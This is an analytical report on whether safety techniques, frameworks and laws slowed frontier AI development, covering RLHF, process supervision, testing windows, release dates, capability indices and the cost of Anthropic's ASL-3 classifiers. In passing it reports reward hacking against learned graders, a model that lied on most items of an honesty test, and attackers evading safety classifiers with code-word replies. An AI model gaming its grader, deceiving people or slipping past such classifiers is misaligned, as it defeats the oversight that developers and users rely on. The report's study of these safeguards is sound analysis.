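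Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet important to companies' revenue and that imitation learning worked nearly as well. He also thought safety researchers did not account for much of total progress because there were too few of them and they focused too little on speed.

A commenter, whom Christiano's footnote calls Oliver, disagreed strongly. Oliver thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Oliver estimated that it had also drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its convenient chat interface and to the public not knowing how good language models had become.

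They then tried to estimate how much the release of ChatGPT sped up AI development. Oliver guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, and thought it might bring artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) forward by one or two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, the effect would be less than a week. His overall estimate was that the release brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks.

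Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into general intelligence than most AI investment does. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies RLHF saved at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would put RLHF's share much lower, since he thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

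These are guesses by two well-informed people, neither of whom was neutral. Christiano was defending his own work, and Oliver had spent two years arguing that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

Both also wrote in early 2023, before reinforcement learning became a standard way to teach language models to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm that simplifies PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. If RLHF gave companies early practice at this kind of training, the 2023 estimates leave out part of its effect. That part may be small, because PPO was a general-purpose algorithm and DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned from automatically checked answers without human preferences.

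### Would it have happened anyway?

The basic idea of RLHF was older than the safety project. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and they cited experiments with human feedback going back to 2009. Their main contribution was to make the approach work with modern neural networks and on much harder tasks.

Someone else might have taken that step later. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Oliver answered that Schulman was also partly motivated by safety. Oliver's stronger point was that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training when ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from the same group at OpenAI. The time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was almost two and a half years,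 not the year and a half Oliver gave, and the longer gap strengthens this argument.

One comparison that might show what companies would have built without RLHF is between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. However, text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, so the comparison understates the value of human feedback, and OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data as well.

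The other comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies. Oliver took it as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was commercially unviable. But the idea that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF was a guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, unlike two earlier models trained without RLHF.

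Safety researchers probably sped up the development of RLHF, but nobody has measured by how much. One commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it made no difference. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering matters because it makes things happen sooner.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Process supervision was a later candidate for a negative alignment tax. It rewards a model for each correct step in its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only a correct final answer. The safety argument is that process supervision teaches a model to reason in ways that people have approved, while outcome supervision may teach it to reach correct answers by bad reasoning.

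In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems and used them to train a reward model. They then used the reward model to select the best of many solutions written by another model. On recent examinations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the selected solutions were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on whether final answers were correct.

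The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of supervision differed, and process supervision again performed better. They described this as a negative alignment tax, but said they did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. Their experiments didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

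DeepSeek later trained a strong reasoning model, R1-Zero, without process supervision. The model's rewards depended on whether its final answers were correct and in the right format, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek had tried rewarding individual steps early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company gave up this approach because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was correct. A learned reward model also encouraged reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits flaws in its grader to get high scores.

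*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several newer versions of the method, including PRIME, which learns to score steps using only labels for final answers. This saves the cost of having people label each step, but it also removes their judgement of the steps, which was much of the safety case for the method. A company that adopts PRIME for its performance may therefore get less of the original safety benefit.

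Tice and colleagues found that teaching safety during pretraining slightly lowered capability scores rather than raising them. They point out that their method needs no new algorithm, which should make it easier for companies to adopt.

### From a useful technique to a requirement

A rule requiring a safety technique changes a company's behaviour only if the technique costs more than it earns, or if the company hasn't realised that it is profitable. The commercial success of RLHF therefore suggests that companies needed no rule to adopt it. The techniques that a rule would have to impose are more likely to be costly, so RLHF is a poor guide to them.

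A requirement could still help if it made companies look for useful techniques they would otherwise have missed. Economists have proposed a similar effect for environmental regulation, known as the Porter hypothesis. A requirement may also make a company finish a particular safeguard sooner. But the researchers who developed RLHF chose the project themselves, so it is not an example of either effect. OpenAI was already selling access to InstructGPT in January 2022, before any leading company had a safety framework. Lightman and colleagues also chose their own project, and published their results in May 2023, a few months before Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy.

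Current frameworks also mostly require tests, security and safeguards against misuse. A company can meet these requirements without discovering a better way to train models.

### Good news or bad news?

People who agree on what RLHF did can still disagree about whether to welcome it. Those who worry that companies will neglect safety are glad that a safety technique can be profitable, because even careless companies will use it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* takes this view, since it regards the push towards more powerful AI as practically unstoppable. People who want more time to prepare see the technique's profitability as a problem, because more useful models attract more investment, which pays for the next generation.

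A commenter on the post noted that safety research can make AI more useful on average while safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous advanced AI is ten years away and safe advanced AI is twelve years away. A technique that takes a year off both leaves them nine and eleven years away. Development is faster, but safe AI still arrives two years after dangerous AI, and there is a year less to prepare. A technique that sped up only safe AI would avoid this problem, and the post's writers replied that they hoped for techniques that favour safe AI.

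Christiano thought the lost time mattered little because not much safety work was happening each week in 2018. He expected most of the useful safety research to come later, when researchers could study systems closer to being dangerous. He also argued that if RLHF were held back, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they noticed. One commenter doubted that more advanced AI would create better conditions for safety research, since it would also help reckless people. Even if Christiano was right about 2018, his argument is weaker for a week lost now, when many more people work on safety and current systems are much closer to the ones he thought would be most useful to study.

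## Testing time, release dates and capability trends since the commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If these measures had slowed development a great deal, companies would probably have spent longer on testing, released models less often or improved them more slowly. The public record shows none of these changes, although a delay of several weeks could easily go unnoticed.

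### Testing windows

OpenAI gave testers up to six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, had only days, according to a Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

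GPT-4's long testing period came before any company had a safety framework, and OpenAI's testing became shorter after the commitments. This does not necessarily contradict the commitments, because frameworks usually set when and how often a company must test, and a company can meet that requirement quickly.

OpenAI attributed the change partly to efficiency gains from automating many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency gains are plausible, since building a test for the first time takes much longer than running it again. Leike described a similar time saving in OpenAI's alignment work, which fell from nine months to three.

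But OpenAI also seems to have saved time by skipping tests. It had committed to training special versions of its models to measure how much they could help someone with tasks such as making a biological weapon. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder pointed out that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

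Testers can miss problems that take time to find if the testing period is short. GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months into their work, according to a source quoted by Windows Central. Testers with better tools might now find the same problems in days, but no published comparison shows this.

Developers can also save time by testing a model before it is finished. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that outside attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and two studies of how well the model persuades people, used a near-final version. All the other evaluations used the launched version. The two versions shared a base model and differed by small improvements in post-training, so OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. Testing early means the launch doesn't have to wait for the slowest tests, which need people. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice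 to test an earlier version, and this objection is stronger the more a model changes after testing.

Outside evaluators have had similar trouble. METR had "relatively little time" to test o3, and less than it had for o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation as involving about a thousand runs, which could finish in a day if nothing went wrong. In practice, the process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check whether the model cheated. An evaluator who gets a model a few days before launch therefore can't finish in time.

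METR's update log also suggests that companies don't wait for its results before releasing a model. METR published figures for o3 on the day of release and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a day after release. In 2026 the gaps were longer: 15 days for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 36 for GPT-5.4 and 55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gaps don't measure testing time, because METR has limited staff and may start late or hold a result until it is confident in it.

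The available dates for other companies are less direct evidence of testing time. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its system card appeared, but they were also using and improving it during that time. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and described it as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The model became generally available 13 days later, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company. That interval could include safety work, server preparation or a staged launch that Google would have chosen anyway.

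### What evaluations cost

The best-known estimate of testing costs is $235,000 for a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, compared this with estimated training costs of $191 million for Google's Gemini and $78 million for GPT-4. Testing would have added about 0.12% and 0.3% to those costs, respectively.

Wilson, an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, argued that Congress could require testing without slowing innovation. Wilson calls the arithmetic "back-of-the-napkin" and does not break down the $235,000, so readers cannot check which tests the figure covers.

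Training has become more expensive since Wilson's estimate. Wilson cited a forecast that a single run would cost $1 billion by 2027, which would reduce the share to 0.02%. Evaluations have probably become more expensive too. METR's set includes tasks that would take a skilled person more than eight hours, and its agents attempt each task six times. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, with outside testing in several of these areas. Even if evaluations cost forty times Wilson's figure, they would still cost less than 1% of a $1 billion training run.

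A small testing bill doesn't guarantee a short delay, though, and the delay can cost far more than the tests. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. That is about $55 million a day. If delaying a model by a day cost the company 1% of that day's revenue, it would lose $550,000, more than twice Wilson's estimate for all the tests. The cost that might lead a company to resist testing is therefore mostly that of the delay, which Wilson's percentages leave out.

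### How often companies release better models

Counting only the releases that beat every earlier model from the same company is fairer than counting every release. Companies now sell many small, cheap versions of each model, so a full count would be misleading.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists each release from January 2023 to 13 August 2026 that raised its company's best score. The last row adds some later releases that Epoch's list does not cover. That row is incomplete, especially for Anthropic, so the calculations below leave it out.

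| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Sep 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude Instant (9 Aug) | PaLM 2-L (17 May) |
| Oct 2023–May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (9 Apr), GPT-4o (13 May) | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec), Gemini 1.5 Pro (14 May) |
| Jun–Dec 2024 | GPT-4o update (6 Aug), o1-mini (12 Sep), o1 (17 Dec) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), its update (22 Oct) | Gemini 1.5 Pro update (24 Sep), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
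| 2025 | o3 (16 Apr), o3-pro (10 Jun), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5 Pro (7 Oct), GPT-5.2 Pro (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), 2.5 Pro update (5 Jun), 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| 1 Jan–13 Aug 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 Pro (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 Pro (23 Apr) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug) |
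| Later in 2026 (partial) | GPT-6 Astra (about the start of Sep) | | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), three more Gemini 4 models by 18 Nov |

The average interval for each period is the number of months multiplied by three for the three companies, then divided by the number of releases.

| Period | Months | Releases that set a company record | Average months between them, per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first framework (Jan–Sep 2023) | 9 | 4 | 6.8 |
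| First framework to Seoul (Oct 2023–May 2024) | 8 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Seoul to SB 53 (Jun 2024–Dec 2025) | 19 | 21 | 2.7 |
| After SB 53 (1 Jan–13 Aug 2026) | 7.4 | 9 | 2.5 |

The interval fell after each date. Some of these releases barely improved on the previous model, but the interval still falls if gains of less than one point are left out, with values of 6.8, 4.8, 3.2 and 2.8 months in the same order. The first period is the least reliable because Epoch's list starts in 2023 and a company's first model on it automatically counts as a record.

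More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. A company that used to save a year's improvements for one launch may now release them in four steps. Still, the release count seems to contradict the simple prediction that each new set of commitments would make better models rarer.

### Capability trends

Measuring ability over time avoids the problem of small steps. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6 points a year among models that don't reason at length, and has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate went from about 8 points a year to about 15.

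The two analyses put the apparent turning point in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, and September 2024, four months after it. Neither date matches a commitment. The dates differ by five months because the analyses used different starting points and grouped the models differently. With dates this uncertain, a trend could appear to change at the time of a commitment by coincidence. Both analyses found that progress became faster.

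It is hard to test whether the capability trend changed at the date of any individual commitment. GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year, far longer than any model since (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The highest score therefore stayed the same for the six months before Anthropic's first framework and the five months after it, so there is no change in slope to measure.

The Seoul date provides slightly more evidence of a change. The best score rose by only 2.6 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. Reasoning models explain much of the later acceleration, but progress also sped up without them, with the best score rising by almost 9 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. However, GPT-4's unusually high score makes the earlier period look slow, and there is no evidence here linking the later gains to the commitments made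 at the summit.

Whether capabilities have grown faster or slower than the trend since SB 53 depends on the end date used. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record when the law took effect, and Claude Fable 5 beat it by 7.4 points in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, slightly faster than the trend. No public model on Epoch's list had beaten Fable 5 by 13 August, and measuring to that date lowers the rate to 11 points a year, slower than the trend.

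Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data, lists a frontier score of 174 by late 2026. Epoch's trend line would reach about 169 in early December, so the longer wait in the summer doesn't seem to have lasted. The comparison is rough because Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's table lists the first version of GPT-4 at 126.

To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR first times skilled people as they attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then tests the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours would be expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

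In METR's original data, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which also fell between commitments. METR has reported no sign that the exponential growth is slowing.

This measure provides little evidence about 2026, when the legal requirements began. By May, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. It also found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. A change in the trend after January 2026 could occur because the test has too few hard tasks.

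The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is also weaker support than it might seem, because both use tasks that people can score easily, and companies train their models heavily on such tasks. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that three of the four measures it examined had accelerated with reasoning models and the fourth had not.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate until Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed the jump to more computing and investment. The steady rise gives no sign that Google's safety framework slowed the company down, but outsiders cannot check how Google chose the tests or which models it included.

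### How large a delay the trends could hide

Individual models scatter around the ECI trend, so a short delay would not be detectable. In June 2026, Epoch's trend line was at about 162, with a 90% prediction interval of about 159 to 167 for a new record model. The trend rises 14 points a year, so the lower end of that interval is about 11 weeks behind the line. An otherwise on-trend model released six weeks late would be only 1.6 points below the line, well within the interval.

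A permanent slowdown would eventually become visible, because one model after another would fall below the line. If a rule cut the growth rate by a tenth, the loss would be 1.4 points in the first year. Scores would take about two years to reach the lower edge, although a run of low scores might suggest a slowdown sooner.

On 13 August 2026, the record was 2 points below the line, equal to about seven weeks of progress. That gap doesn't by itself show that the 2026 training pauses had an effect. The record was also 2.2 points below the line in late March 2025 and 3.6 points below in mid-November 2025, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Because the line keeps rising, the record falls behind whenever a few weeks pass without a better model.

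Time horizons are no more sensitive to testing delays. If they double every seven months, a two-week delay makes the horizon about 5% shorter than it would otherwise have been, and a six-week delay makes it about 13% shorter. METR describes its confidence intervals for time horizons as very wide.

Dating models by their release also distorts the trend. GPT-4 spent about six months in testing, so OpenAI had reached its level of ability well before March 2023. Some testers of o3 had only days. If each model was essentially complete when testing began, the ability gained between the two took about 31 months to develop, although their release dates are only 25 months apart. The rate of improvement is 10 points a year when measured from release dates and 8 when measured from the start of testing. Shorter testing would make progress look about 24% faster, even if researchers were no quicker at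 improving the models.

Longer waits before release would have the opposite effect, as would restricted access. For example, Claude Mythos Preview does not appear in Epoch's list of public models.

### What else changed

Much else was changing when the commitments were made. The computing power used for AI grows about fivefold each year, according to Globaia, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The move to reasoning models began four months after the Seoul summit. If the best models would have gained 16 points a year without any commitments, and the commitments reduced that by two, the chart would still show a large acceleration, to 14 points a year.

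AI has also begun to help with research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every day of human work. They were running more experiments per researcher than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. If AI is speeding up research, it could hide a delay from safety rules that began around the same time.

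Google's accounts of how much AI speeds up its own AI development are hard to reconcile. In its October report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. But in an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Perhaps AI sped up some parts of the work but not the whole process. The October report found that some components were becoming automated while people remained involved, and about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

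Google's year also shows how a before-and-after comparison of one company can make a slowdown look like the effect of a new law. After SB 53 took effect, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and then nothing above its cheaper Flash models for more than seven months, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) noted. But OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing record models under the same law, and Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) gave other explanations for Google's slowdown. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training said the company had neglected agentic coding (writing software with little supervision) while it defended its search business from ChatGPT. Other sources described burnout and anger over a military contract.

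Google then released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists them as Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Both the earlier lull and these rapid releases can be explained without any tightening or relaxation of the rules.

In August, FutureSearch gave Argon less than a 10% chance of becoming generally available before about March 2027, but it became available in October. Forecasts that can be wrong by at least five months are too imprecise to show whether a release was delayed by two weeks.

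### Gates that fit the schedule

Release dates are also weak evidence of the effect of a requirement that a company adjusts when it becomes inconvenient. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had run the tests. Windows Central quoted a source saying the company had "basically failed at the process". When the launch date is already set, testing has to finish by that date, and the release record will show no delay whatever the tests find.

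Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, collected several later cases. One concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics thought that, under the company's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting against its users' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability. No outside body could settle the disagreement before the model went on sale.

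The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said its evaluations of the older model applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, the public had access to the model before the document was published, and the document did not delay that first release.

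The clearest case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In its August 2025 framework, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

A campaign group has reason to look for failures, and a list of them will leave out the times a company quietly waited. Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment from its framework in February 2026 is also different from these cases, because the company changed the rule openly. Still, the cases offer another possible explanation for short delays besides efficient testing. A requirement may add no time because the company has automated it or because the company has reinterpreted it. The release date would be the same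 either way, but enforcing the requirement would have very different effects.

In a September 2026 essay described by Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that confidence in monitoring would increasingly limit AI progress, because the written reasoning that companies use to check their models was becoming less reliable. If he is right, the years when companies could meet their own requirements in days will be a poor guide to later ones.

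### Companies with stronger and weaker frameworks

If frameworks slow companies down, companies with weaker frameworks should improve faster. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked each published framework for nine elements, such as conditions for halting development and rules on how often to test, which allows a rough comparison. The next table lists how many elements each company's framework had in December 2025 and the company's best ECI scores at the end of 2024 and on 13 August 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the twelve companies with published frameworks.

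| Company | Elements in its framework | Best score, end of 2024 | Best score, 13 Aug 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 134.3 | 162.5 | 28.2 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 142.7 | 161.7 | 19.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 135.2 | 157.1 | 22.0 |
| Meta | 9 | 129.0 | 155.2 | 26.2 |
| xAI | 6 | 130.8 | 156.2 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek | none published | 133.1 | 155.2 | 22.1 |
| Alibaba | none published | 129.1 | 156.4 | 27.4 |

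The four companies with all nine elements gained 23.8 points on average, and the two without a published framework gained 24.7. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. Anthropic gained the most, although Gallagher considered its framework the strongest commitment any frontier company had made before the 2026 revision.

A company's starting score seems to matter more to its gains than its framework does. OpenAI started well ahead and gained the least, while Meta and Alibaba started with the lowest scores and gained a lot, probably because following a method that has worked elsewhere is easier than finding a new one. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern. The number of elements is also a crude measure of strictness, since a framework can include a halting condition that the company never expects to meet.

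xAI's progress slowed at about the time it published its complete safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. Its best score rose at 28 points a year between December 2024 and July 2025, but at only 8 or 9 points a year from then until August 2026. The framework can hardly have caused the slowdown, because xAI released a model over its own honesty limit within a week of publishing it. By July 2025 xAI's best model had also almost caught up with OpenAI's, and further progress was likely to be harder with or without a framework.

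## Safeguards required at capability thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives a closer look at the burden of complying with a framework, which counting the framework's elements doesn't show. In May 2025 the company launched a model under its third level of safeguards, the first time it had gone beyond its baseline protections. In February 2026 it withdrew most of the commitments that would have applied to more dangerous models.

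### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began as a set of if-then commitments that required the company to have certain safeguards before going further if a model had a certain dangerous ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, has four steps.

1. Anthropic sets a capability threshold. The first one for weapons, CBRN-3 (short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
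2. The company tests its models. A short check shows whether a model is notably more capable than the last one that had a full assessment. This means either a gain on automated tests worth at least a fourfold increase in training compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. If so, a full assessment follows, ideally within about a month. It uses versions of the model without safety training, which could hide dangerous abilities.
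3. If Anthropic can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it. For CBRN-3, this means applying AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the model's weights.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic must restrict the model and further training until they are.

Of the two ASL-3 standards, only the security standard could directly delay when Anthropic reached a given level of capability. Without the misuse protections, Anthropic could not release the model to customers but could continue training. Without the security protections, it also had to pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that needed them.

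The fourth step also allowed some flexibility. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending requests on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. Anthropic expected that, with these options, it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

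OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly separates deployment from development with its "High" and "Critical" thresholds. Under both policies, each company judges its own compliance, so no outside body could settle the dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Did the safeguards delay Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic was already building its ASL-3 misuse protections in October 2024, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided to apply the ASL-3 standard to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before its policy required them and expected to need time to improve them.

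The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and exempted some vetted customers from the classifiers.

*Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that Anthropic combined more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

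Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these protections on 22 May 2025, and there is no sign that they delayed it. Earlier that month, while the company was still finishing the protections, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers." Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company argues its policy gives it a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, since it could lose customers if a model is late.

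The release dates fit that account. Opus 4 came out 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas the two previous Anthropic models to set a company record each took about 125 days. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that didn't need ASL-3, came out the same day as Opus 4. Anthropic could have released it earlier if the safeguards had been holding up Opus 4. This is weak evidence, because the company may have wanted to launch the two together, and a delay of a week or two would not show up in these dates.

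Having the safeguards ready may even have saved time. Anthropic found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it, and the company was still working this out for Opus 4 at launch. Because Anthropic had already applied the stricter standard, it didn't have to wait for the answer and only had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

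However, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet eight days before the launch. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders, which the policy defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor.

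Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) suggests that the difference was large. Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, recalled that some people at Anthropic had understood ASL-3 to mean that even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access couldn't steal the weights. He thought this was unrealistic in the time the company had. Others understood it to set a lower bar, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. Opus 4 launched under the narrower standard with no visible delay. Under the broader reading, Anthropic might have had to postpone the launch or find a substitute measure.

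### What the classifiers cost

The clearest measurements of the burden of ASL-3 concern the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) describes the first version, which added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Most of these extra refusals were presumably mistakes, since few users ask for help with weapons.

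The classifiers Anthropic deployed in May were smaller and designed to make fewer mistaken refusals. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that these changes might have made the system easier to bypass than the version in its large public test. Anthropic described the extra computing only as "moderate", and some of the saving may have come from accepting weaker protection.

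Later versions reduced the compute needed without that trade-off. The older system checked answers separately from the questions, so an attacker could ask the model to reply in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first introduced an "exchange classifier" that read both together, which used about 50% more compute.

They then reduced the compute required in two stages. First, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed only the suspicious part, about 10%, to a larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model that is answering. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe needs almost no extra compute.

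The last column of the table is a rough estimate that assumes the older system in the 2026 comparison had the same 23.7% overhead as the first version.

| System | Reported computing cost | Reported refusals | Estimated addition to the cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, January 2025 | 23.7% of the model's running cost | 0.38% of conversations, added | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 times the older system | | 36% |
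| Two-stage screening | 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier | | 7% |
| Final version with probes, January 2026 | 40 times less than the exchange classifier | 0.05% of traffic, flagged | 0.9% |

Within a year, the extra computing fell from about a quarter of what the model itself used to perhaps a hundredth. The final version was also the hardest to bypass of all the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is approximate because the two figures come from different samples. The mistaken refusals probably affect mostly biologists and chemists, which the averages don't show.

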